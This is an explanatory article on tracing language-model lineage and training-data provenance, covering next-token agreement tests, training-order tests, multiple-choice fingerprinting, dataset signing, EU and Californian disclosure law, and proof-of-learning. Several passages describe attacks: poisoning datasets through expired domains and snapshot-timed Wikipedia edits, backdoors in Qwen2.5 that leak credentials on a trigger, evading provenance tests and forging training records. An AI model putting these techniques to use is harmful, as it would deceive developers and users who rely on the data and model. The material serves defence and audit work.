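A company can sell access to a model through an API (an online interface that takes prompts and returns text) without releasing the weights. An investigator who suspects that the model descends from someone else's model must then rely on its outputs. If the model is used to write posts for a social media account, the investigator sees only the posts and can't choose the prompts.

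A model's outputs can still contain evidence of its parent, because fine-tuning leaves many of the parent's output patterns in place, including ones that have nothing to do with the new task. This evidence is hard to interpret because unrelated models also share patterns.

### Counting matching next words

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the suspect model and a candidate parent the same unfinished sentences, each 5 to 20 words long, and compares only the first token each model adds. One prompt is "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", which could continue in many ways. "To be or not to" would be useless because almost every model continues it with "be". If the API chooses tokens partly at random, the investigator repeats each prompt and takes the most frequent first token.

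The similarity between candidate $f$ and suspect $g$ is the share of the $T$ prompts on which they agree:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\right]$$

No fixed value of $\mu$ indicates that one model descends from another. Among the small base models that Nikolić and colleagues compared, the average pair agreed on 33% of prompts. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium agreed on 64%, although neither is a fine-tune of the other. The investigator therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that it can't have come from. The candidate parent must agree with the suspect more often than every control does, by a larger margin than chance would explain.

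Here is an invented example. A suspect agrees with a candidate parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 540. The two shares average 0.58, and the usual test for comparing two proportions gives

$$z=\frac{0.62-0.54}{\sqrt{2\times 0.58\times 0.42/1000}}\approx 3.6$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.00015. If the investigator tried 100 candidate parents before finding this one, the p-value has to be below 0.05/100, or 0.0005, because each extra candidate is another chance of a false match. The result is still significant at that threshold. It would not be after a search through 400 candidates, where the threshold is 0.000125, let alone all 2.9 million records on Hugging Face.

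Comparing one candidate with many controls also requires many tests, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With 100 controls, the smallest of the 100 p-values must be below 0.05/100, the next below 0.05/99, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. In the example, every other control agrees with the suspect on fewer than 540 prompts, so every p-value is at most 0.00015, which is below even the strictest threshold of 0.0005.

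The choice of controls matters more than the correction. Suppose the investigator had overlooked an unrelated model that agrees with the suspect on 615 prompts. Including that model as a control would raise the largest p-value to about 0.41, and the test would no longer support the claimed parentage.

### Accuracy on 600 models

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. One benchmark had 100 fine-tunes of ten popular models. The other had 531 models with under a billion weights, of which 383 had a known parent among 57 base models and 148 had none. The researchers ran the test without specifying an expected parent. For each model, they picked the most similar base model and checked that it beat all the others.

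With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents the method named were correct (precision), and it identified 80–90% of the derived models (recall). Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the second benchmark's labels, since the researchers inferred some of them from model names and similar weights.

Using more prompts doesn't fix the false accusations. On the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, even a slight resemblance between two models that learned from similar text can become statistically significant. A poor set of controls lowers precision far more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second, which included specialised medical and coding models.

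*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct counterexample using Pythia, a family of research models whose training data and data order are public. Two Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, trained separately on nearly the same text, agreed on 79.8% of prompts. One of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1%. The closest of ten controls reached 64.5%, so the agreement test would have classified the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

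The conditions were somewhat unfavourable to the test, because the prompts came from text that both models had probably trained on and none of the controls was a Pythia model. But an investigator testing a real suspect model doesn't know what it was trained on, and so can't be sure that any of the controls trained on similar data.

### A test that uses the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so this order differs between separate runs even if they use identical documents. The order leaves a trace because models partly forget what they learned early on and predict text from late in training slightly better. The "palimpsestic" in the title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment scraped and reused, on which the older writing still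 shows faintly.

The investigator takes a random sample of passages from the parent's training data, notes the step $t_i$ at which the parent saw each passage $x_i$, and obtains the probability that the suspect gives to it. Some passages are easier for any model to predict, so the investigator divides by the probability from an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between this ratio and the training step:

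$$\phi=\rho\left(\left\{\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)}\right\},\ \{t_i\}\right)$$

If the suspect is independent of the parent's training run, the correlation should be zero apart from chance. If it descends from the parent, it should assign slightly higher probabilities to later passages. The effect is small, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1 in the unmodified models, but the test can use a very large sample. Across a million passages, chance correlations are typically around $1/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.001. A correlation of 0.01 would be ten times that, with a p-value of roughly $10^{-23}$.

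The test correlates the probabilities with the parent's training order, so the investigator needs to know that order. The p-values are exact because the order is random. An outsider can run the test for Pythia or OLMo, whose training orders are public, but only Alibaba could run it for Qwen. A developer that doesn't want to publish everything could disclose the order of one part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

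Investigators also have to trust that the training order is genuine. A dishonest developer could query a rival's model, sort its own documents by the probabilities that model assigns them, and present the result as its training order. Publishing a commitment to the order before the rival's model was released would rule this out.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. Of the 29 Pythia derivatives, 25 had p-values of $10^{-8}$ or less. All 12 OLMo derivatives had p-values below $10^{-4}$, nine of them below $10^{-13}$. Unrelated models, including Llama 3 8B, showed no significant correlation with Pythia's data order.

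The test also found evidence that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, is mislabelled. The model shows no trace of the deduplicated data's order, but it does match the order of the original data, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

Heavy further training weakens the signal but doesn't easily remove it. An OLMo model still matched the order of its first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens of training, with a p-value below $10^{-10}$. A later version did so after another 2.3 trillion tokens, with a p-value below $10^{-4}$. The four Pythia derivatives with p-values above $10^{-8}$ were all among the smallest tested. Three of them had p-values between 0.03 and 0.64. Further training had erased the evidence in these three, probably by accident, and had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text, with errors of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with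 about 3 for their parents.

These tests require many queries. They used 6.4 million tokens of training text for each Pythia derivative and at least 64 million for each OLMo derivative. The researchers estimate that a 64-million-token test would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. Many APIs don't reveal probabilities, but the investigator can send the start of each passage and record whether the model continues it with the right token. With 3 million passages and one try at each, this gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B.

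### When only the text is available

If nobody can query the suspect, its text may still contain traces of the parent's training order, because models sometimes repeat phrases they have memorised and do so more often with recent ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues counted how many short phrases, up to eight tokens long, the suspect's text shared with each batch of Pythia's training data, then checked whether later batches had more matches. They used a checkpoint from step 100,000 as the parent and later checkpoints as its descendants. These are the median p-values:

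| Extra training after the parent | 1.28 million tokens of text | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 43% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Even an unmodified copy had a median p-value of 0.30 when the investigator had 640,000 tokens, which is more text than most accounts will ever post. The method might still help a developer estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from its model.

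Their other method needs far less text but more computing. The developer repeats the last part of training several times from a late checkpoint, reshuffling the same documents each time. If the suspect's text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained versions. In tests with a tiny model trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for p-values below 0.001, but the test lost its power after the model was fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

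For a larger trial, the researchers used versions of OLMo 2 that Ai2 had already trained on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014 for the model with 7 billion weights, but a quarter of the trials gave values of 0.06 or more. The results are erratic because there were only two reshuffled models to compare with. A few hundred words can therefore justify suspicion about an unmodified model without confirming it.

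### Naming more than one ancestor

The agreement test of Nikolić and colleagues identifies at most one parent. If the candidates include both the suspect's parent and its grandparent, their scores may be too close for either to win clearly, and the test then reports no parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead.

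The method measures the distance between the suspect model and every candidate on up to 100,000 prompts, either by checking whether their next tokens differ or by comparing the tokens' meanings. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. The test shuffles the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, finds the closest candidate again, and repeats this 1,000 times. If no more than 5% of the shuffles produce a candidate that stands out as much as the real one, the method adds the real one to the set of possible parents and removes it from the pool. It repeats the procedure until no remaining candidate stands out.

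The benchmark had 455 models with 135 million to 3 billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases. Its average size was 2.1, so it rarely included other candidates.

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the title suggests. Qiu and colleagues state that, with enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. But their proof defines true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest average distance to the suspect, and they found that a grandparent is usually further away than a parent. A second theorem covers grandparents if every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate, which an investigator can't know in advance.

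The answer key also has gaps, because it relies on the parent each uploader declared. For example, the list of pre-trained models includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is itself built on Qwen, as its name indicates. A missing link like this can make two related models count as unrelated.

### Shared wrong answers

Comparing next words can fail on a chat service, because the service wraps every message in a template, often with hidden instructions, and a model that receives an unfinished sentence may reply to it instead of continuing it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, where the phrasing of the reply doesn't matter as long as the choice is clear. It defines a decision region as the set of questions for which a model chooses a particular option, and tests whether the suspect has inherited the source model's regions.

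Unrelated models can give the same correct answers, so the useful questions are ones the source model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam-style questions, and ask each one four times with the options in different positions. They keep questions on which the source usually picks the same wrong answer and prefers it by a clear margin, but an unrelated model seldom picks it. The best 40 questions, each in four arrangements, give 160 answers to compare. The score is the share of these on which the suspect model repeats the source's mistake.

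The instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the source's choice on 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3 1.7B, a separately trained model from the same company, did so on 10 of 40, which is what random guessing among four options would give. On 40 randomly chosen questions the difference was much smaller, with 32 matches for the instruction-tuned version and 21 for Qwen3 1.7B.

The full benchmark had 56 models in seven groups, each with a base model and seven derivatives, which made 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Stemma gave a related pair a higher score than an unrelated pair 96.7% of the time. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs. That 1% is about seven unrelated pairs, so it is a rough estimate. Changing the system prompt, the sampling settings or similar features of the service made little difference.

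Zhang and colleagues ran the older next-word test on the same models, and it ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 55.6% of the time, barely better than chance. When they sent every model raw text without the chat template, the figure rose to 98.8%, slightly above Stemma's 96.5%. The next-word test therefore works well if the investigator can send raw prompts, but many commercial services don't allow this. Stemma needs the source model's token probabilities to select the questions, and a suspect model that can handle multiple-choice questions reliably.

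### Distilled students, merged parents and negative results

Distillation makes it unclear what a match means. A model like DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen started from Qwen's weights but was trained on R1's answers, so it could resemble either. Zhang and colleagues count a distilled model as related only to the model whose weights it started from. They included six distilled models, which account for 12 of the 98 related pairs. Stemma missed 12 related pairs, so its overall detection rate doesn't rule out that it missed every pair involving a distilled model.

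The agreement tests measure only resemblance, so they can't distinguish copied weights from copied answers. The training-order test may not distinguish them either. If a model's text carries traces of its training order, a student trained on enough of that text might learn those traces. A low p-value would then correctly show that the student depends on the teacher's training run, but not that anyone copied the weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't test a student of this kind.

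Merged models are easier to trace when all the parents come from the same base model. The training-order test detected derivatives made by averaging several fine-tuned versions of one model, and Stemma's benchmark includes one merged model in each of its seven groups. A merge of two different lineages could defeat the agreement test, as a parent and grandparent do, because the merged model may not agree clearly more with one parent than with the other. Qiu and colleagues mention merging as a reason to return a set of models, but the multiple ancestors in their experiments are successive generations of fine-tuning.

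They also found that resemblance fades with each generation, faster in wording than in meaning. After heavy fine-tuning, a negative result from either agreement test may therefore mean only that the remaining resemblance is too weak to detect. Using too few prompts can also cause a false negative, as can a control model that secretly descends from the candidate, because it raises the baseline the candidate has to exceed.

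Qiu and colleagues propose using their p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", where a high value supports a company's claim that its model is original. In their tests, the average was above 0.85 for models with no ancestor in the pool of candidates and close to zero for models with one. But a high p-value shows only that the investigator didn't find a connection, and a company could get a high value by leaving the real parent out of the pool.

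A supplier that controls the API could also disguise the model's outputs without retraining it. Because MMLU is public, for example, the supplier could change the model's answers to its questions, although investigators could respond by writing their own questions and keeping them secret. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested against a supplier that tries to evade detection. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for an accusation, and a low score is not enough on its own to clear a supplier.

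## Who supplies training data and what can be verified about them

Comparing weights or outputs can link a model to its parent, but it can't show who supplied either model's training text. Even when the training data is published, as with Olmo 3, readers often can't tell who wrote a document or whether the dataset's copy matches what the author published.

### Kinds of data contributor

Much of the text used for pre-training comes from people who write on the web, including journalists, scientists, programmers and forum members. Many of them write under pseudonyms, and few ever deal with the model's developer. A site's owner can edit or replace any page on the site, including pages other people wrote. If the domain registration lapses, this control passes to whoever buys the domain next.

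Wikipedia's editors are a small group with a large influence on training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model. It made up 1.5% of the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models.

Dataset compilers choose the sources, filter them and often add captions or labels. A compiler's mistake can therefore affect every model trained on the dataset.

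Developers also pay annotators to write example answers and rank a model's answers, usually recruiting them through vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI or through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) points out that developers can also infer preferences from votes on forums such as Reddit, so people who have only upvoted comments may also be data contributors. Large companies can add data from their own customers, such as the emails and searches that Google holds.

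Models are contributors too when developers train on text they generated, as DeepSeek did with R1's answers.

### Five claims about one document

An auditor who wants to verify where a document came from has five things to establish, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the document | Identity checks, account records, signatures | Whether the supplier wrote it, and whether it is harmless |
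| What exactly it was | Content hash | Whether someone had tampered with it before the hashing |
| When someone captured it | Dated snapshot | What it contained earlier or later |
| By what right the developer uses it | Licence audit | Whether the person who granted the licence owned the text |
| By what route it reached the training run | Signed datasets, bills of materials, the data order | Whether the run really used it |

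Good evidence for one claim about training data does little to support other claims about the same data. Two laboratories can use a hash to prove that they hold identical copies of a novel, even if neither knows who scanned it. A publisher can prove that it licensed the novel to a developer, but the developer may have trained on a pirated copy with missing chapters.

Identity checks work best for annotators, because a vendor has to pay them and can ask for documents. The vendor still can't be sure that an annotator wrote an answer rather than pasting it from a chatbot. For most web authors, the only identity record is an email address held by the site.

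Content credentials combine several claims about a file in one record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains the standard for them. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement to a photo, which can list the tool, the time and the edits, along with a hash that ties the statement to that photo. If someone alters the photo later, the hash no longer matches. But anyone can remove the statement, and most web content never had one, so its absence proves very little. A valid statement also doesn't make the picture truthful, since a camera can sign a photo of a forged document. The main problem for language models is that dataset compilers usually extract a page's text and discard the images and metadata around it, including any credentials.

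The right to use a document is often poorly recorded even where a licence exists. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and traced their licences back to the original sources. It reported that popular hosting sites had licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. An audit like this can reveal that a compiler relabelled a non-commercial dataset as free for any use. It is much less useful against a malicious contributor, who can attach a valid licence to a poisoned document.

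### One web page from capture to training batch

Suppose a beekeeper blogs under the name Apis77 and posts a guide to treating hives for mites. The company that hosts the blog has her email address and a log of when she posted. Outsiders can't see these records, and even if they could, the address might not lead to a real name.

In March a crawler from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web, requests the page. It stores the server's reply with the web address, the time and a hash. This record is the best evidence in the chain because anyone can download it later and recompute the hash. But Common Crawl made the record without a signature from the blog, and the server could have sent the crawler a different page from the one it showed to readers.

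A dataset compiler then runs a program that removes the menus and adverts and keeps the main text. The extracted text has a new hash, unrelated to the first. To connect the two hashes, an auditor has to rerun the exact version of the program on the original record.

Next the compiler removes duplicates. Suppose a shop that sells mite treatments had copied the guide and changed the recommended dose. The two versions are nearly identical, so the compiler keeps only one, and may not know which came first. If it keeps the shop's version, the dataset gives the shop's address as the source and omits both the beekeeper and the correct dose. An outsider can't discover this from the dataset unless the compiler also publishes a list of what it removed.

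The developer may then have a language model rewrite the guide as questions and answers. The new text has at least two contributors, the shop and the model. A record that gives only the web address, or only the label "synthetic", leaves out one of them.

Finally, the training program converts the text into tokens, joins it to other documents to fill a sequence of fixed length and shuffles the sequences. The guide might end up in batch 412,003. A developer with a complete training record can look up the batch, and Ai2's published data and code let outsiders repeat much of the process for Olmo 3. For a model without published data, an outsider may be able to trace the guide only as far as Common Crawl's copy of the page, which the developer may have filtered out or never downloaded. Even with a complete record, showing that batch 412,003 helped produce the published weights requires separate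 proof.

The beekeeper's guide is a fairly well-documented case. An auditor can establish what Common Crawl captured and when, and may be able to reconstruct the route from there, but has almost no evidence of who wrote the guide. The right to use it may depend on the blog's terms and on copyright exceptions that differ between countries.

### Content that changes after a compiler lists it

Some dataset compilers publish a list of web addresses, usually with captions, instead of the content itself, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Each user then downloads the content separately. This is common for image datasets. Someone who downloads the images years later may get different ones from those the compiler saw.

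Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this gap by buying expired domain names. In each of the ten image datasets they studied, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired by the day it was released.

The researchers then checked whether anyone still downloaded such datasets from the original addresses. They bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

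The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. Within about five months of the release of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million images, 175 million of the images had changed, but the researchers inspected a few thousand of the affected sites and found none that looked malicious. A changed image is therefore very weak evidence of an attack.

A dataset's compiler can protect users against later substitutions by recording a hash of each image when adding it to the list. The user's program then discards any download with a different hash, so nobody has to work out why an image changed. This catches every later substitution, but it also discards many usable images. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, and in 2023 they downloaded the images again. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million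 had the original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, mostly because of harmless changes such as resizing or a different file format.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would make it possible to keep many of these images. But an attacker can craft a different image with the same hash, so perceptual hashing gives little protection against deliberate tampering.

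Recorded hashes don't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. The LAION-5B compilers released hashes of the web addresses and captions, but those hashes stay the same when someone replaces an image, so they can't be used to detect the change.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the compilers, six datasets added hashes of the images. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. But hashes didn't become standard, and three datasets released after the paper's first version, MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had none.

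Compilers who distribute the text itself, as Ai2 does for Olmo 3, avoid the problem of pages changing after capture, but they can still capture a page that someone has already tampered with. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and dataset compilers use these instead of the live site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before then preserves it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to the snapshots could get malicious text into about 6.5% of English articles. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below this figure. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%.

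A hash can't keep vandalism out of a snapshot, because it would simply record the vandalized article, but a delay can help. The researchers calculated that holding a snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Capturing the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from malicious edits timed to the snapshot, assuming attackers don't keep restoring their edits.

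Wikipedia also publishes the time of every edit and the account that made it, so an investigator can later look for edits that someone reverted just after the snapshot. The open web has no such history and no editors who check every page. A collection like Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare it with, and Carlini and colleagues call any decision about which sites to trust "ad-hoc at best".

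### Signed files and bills of materials

A hash protects a user only if the user has the right hash. Someone who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem because only someone with the publisher's secret key can make a valid one, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a format for signing models, which NVIDIA uses in its own model catalogue. NVIDIA says each bundle contains hashes of all the model's files, optional metadata such as the version or training configuration, and one signature that covers everything. If someone swaps the tokenizer but keeps the original weights, the check fails.

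How much a valid signature proves depends on the key. A company can sign with a certificate from an authority that has checked its identity. It can also issue its own certificate, but that only shows users that the same keyholder signed both this release and the last one. The Sigstore service avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to an online account and recording it in a public log. Users can then verify which account signed the model, but they still have to know whose account it is.

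Dataset compilers can sign their files in the same way. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), a project of the standards body OASIS, presents signing as a basis for trust between the producers and users of models. If a developer put the hash of a signed dataset into a model's signed metadata, a user could check that the dataset was the one the developer had named. But the user would still have to trust the developer's claim that the model was trained on it.

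Signing also doesn't stop a publisher, or someone who has stolen its key, from giving one user a different version from everyone else. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of dataset lists, like those for website certificates, so users can check that they all received the same list.

A bill of materials would be a natural place to collect this evidence. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe datasets as well as software. A complete bill could therefore give each dataset's supplier, hash and licence, unlike the sparse lists that Erfan and colleagues generated. Even a complete bill would probably not identify the people who wrote the data, because a single entry for a Common Crawl snapshot covers billions of pages.

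### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, though it exempts many open models from other documentation requirements. The summary requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

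In July 2025, the European Commission published its template for the summary of training data, which covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning. The provider has to name the large public datasets it used and describe private ones in more general terms. It also has to disclose whether it used customer data or synthetic text, and which models on the market generated the synthetic text. For web pages it collected itself, the provider has to describe its crawlers and the collection period, and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template doesn't require a list of documents or any hashes.

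Most people who fine-tune an open model won't have to publish a summary of their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and typical fine-tuning uses far less.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to people in the state. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets online. The statute lists twelve items for this summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected and whether the developer used synthetic data. The duty extends to anyone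 who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning that materially changes its performance, so it may cover some derived models that fall below the EU's threshold.

Neither law is likely to expose a single malicious contributor. Suppose a developer crawls 20 million domains, one of which is an attacker's site with a dozen pages. The European summary would list the 2 million largest domains and probably omit the attacker's. A bigger site might make the list, but only as one name among 2 million. Even a listed name might not identify the attacker, who could have bought a lapsed domain with a familiar name or posted on a large forum, in which case only the forum's name would appear. The Californian summary could be even less specific, since a developer might name Common Crawl as the source of the whole collection.

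The summaries are more useful after someone has identified a bad source by other means. If a named dataset turns out to contain poisoned documents, the summaries can show which developers need to check their models.

### Checking the file before testing the model

On 16 October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), the announcement on Microsoft's security blog, describes the guidance as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. For downloaded models, the two companies advise businesses to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A business should first check the signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and only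 then test how the model behaves. If the developer didn't sign the model, the business should record its integrity as an open risk.

The guidance gives this reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." There is also a practical reason to verify a model before testing it. Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can run a program as soon as someone loads them. A company that loads an unverified model to test it may already have let an attacker into its systems.

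Two recent experiments show that a signature check can catch backdoors that ordinary tests might easily miss. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran in a programming tool and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. In the other experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Both backdoors changed the weights file and therefore its hash.

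Checking for the original developer's signature would expose either model if an attacker passed it off as the original. It wouldn't help if the attacker openly published the altered model as a new fine-tune and signed it, because the signature would be genuine. Nor would it help if the harmful behaviour came from the original training data, because the developer would have signed a model that already contained the backdoor. The guidance therefore uses "provenance" narrowly. It covers how companies can confirm which file they have and who published it, but this doesn't establish which documents the model learned from.

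The companies' later work has focused on model behaviour. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools based partly on the same taxonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes the suite as combining risk definitions and evaluations with further training to correct weaknesses. These tools may help a company improve a model, but the company still has to identify the model first.

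### Known suppliers, anonymous authors

The main objection to verifying contributors is that a verified identity doesn't make text harmless. A reputable publisher can employ a dishonest editor, and someone can steal a trusted account and post from it. An honest person can compile and sign a dataset without noticing a planted page. Strict identity rules would also exclude much good material, because they would rule out most forum posts and many contributions to Wikipedia and open-source software. People who write anonymously for their own safety could not contribute.

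Developers can vary their checks according to how easily a stranger could alter each source. A government's archive of laws might need only a signature. Developers should wait for corrections before using a wiki snapshot, and should check a newly registered site more closely. They already do a crude version of this by blocking websites with a lot of toxic or adult content, a practice Casper and colleagues describe as common but not standardized. Developers also have to watch for changes of ownership, because the new owner of a lapsed web address inherits its good reputation.

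Developers can check the text itself without knowing who supplied it. Casper and colleagues cite a filter for harmful material that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But a filter that looks for dangerous topics may miss a poisoned document about an ordinary topic. Developers could also accept a claim only if it appears on many different sites, which Carlini and colleagues suggest for image captions. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the rule would also exclude accurate information that only one person has published.

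Some developers might prefer to limit how much any one source can contribute, but even a tiny share of the data can be enough for an attack. In a mix of 6 trillion tokens, such as Olmo 3's, a limit of 0.001% per site would still allow 60 million tokens, or 60,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Researchers have planted backdoors with a few hundred documents. A limit of 100 such documents per site would be strict enough to help, but it would remove nearly all of Wikipedia unless the developer made an exception for trusted sources. An attacker could also spread the documents over many cheap sites, and the developer would have to find out who owned them to count them as one source.

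Chan and colleagues propose moving the responsibility from individual authors to a data trust, a national public body that would collect web data and annotators' work, document its decisions, look for poisoned data and license the result to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust is mainly meant to give the public bargaining power over AI companies, but it would also help with provenance. Anonymous authors could still contribute, and auditors could question one accountable collector instead of millions of individual authors.

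Chan and colleagues warn, however, that companies might corrupt the trust's board and that a government might force the trust to suppress inconvenient facts. They also admit that it would be hard to stop small teams from scraping the web and releasing their own models.

A trust could also make fully open models harder to produce. Chan and colleagues want to prevent developers from leaking the trust's data, and suggest hiding marks in the datasets to trace the source of any leak. A developer bound by those terms couldn't publish its training data, so outsiders would have to rely on the trust's inspection of it. With Olmo 3, they can read the training documents themselves.

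## Proving that the declared data produced the weights

Suppose a developer publishes a model and a dataset, and claims to have trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. Hashes and signatures can show whether either file has been changed since, but not whether the dataset produced the model. The developer could also have trained on pirated books, or on the answers to a popular benchmark, and left them out of the published dataset. Upstage showed its training log publicly, but that couldn't settle such a question either.

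Researchers call the outsider who wants proof the verifier. The verifier has to allow for the possibility that the developer is lying.

The most direct proof is to repeat the whole training run and compare the results. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes how a developer can prepare for this. The developer builds a hash tree by hashing every training document, the settings and the starting weights, then hashing those hashes together in groups until a single hash remains. By signing that last hash, the developer commits to everything in the tree. If the tree joins hashes in pairs, the developer can show that it contains a particular document out of a billion by supplying about 30 other hashes, without revealing the other documents.

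The verifier then retrains the model from the same starting weights and should get the same result. This takes as much computing power as the original training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that checked every developer this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

### Re-running parts of the training

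Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced a check that takes less computation in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data and settings used between them. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training from the earlier one to see whether it leads to the later one.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition of a valid record. Let $\theta_i$ be a checkpoint, $x_i$ the data the developer used after it, and $g$ the training procedure. Then every pair of checkpoints has to satisfy

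$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\ g(\theta_i,x_i)\big)\le\epsilon$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

A verifier who re-runs only some segments can miss the false ones. Berghoff calculates the risk for $m$ segments, of which the developer has falsified $a$ and the verifier re-runs $v$ at random. The verifier misses every false segment with a probability of about

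$$\left(1-\frac{a}{m}\right)^v$$

If 5 of the 2,500 segments are false and the verifier re-runs 50 segments, the verifier has only about a 10% chance of catching the developer.

Berghoff also warns that a developer can hide a large amount of undeclared data in one unchecked segment, by understating the number of training steps between two checkpoints and using the extra steps to train on that data. Verifiers can look for pairs of checkpoints whose weights are unusually far apart, but the developer can alter the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change out.

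### Forged training records

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that reproducing a recorded training run shows only that the record is plausible. Another training history may fit the same weights, and a dishonest developer can try to construct one.

The simplest forgery is to list the finished weights as the starting weights. A more careful forger chooses starting weights that are close to the finished ones but still pass statistical tests for randomness.

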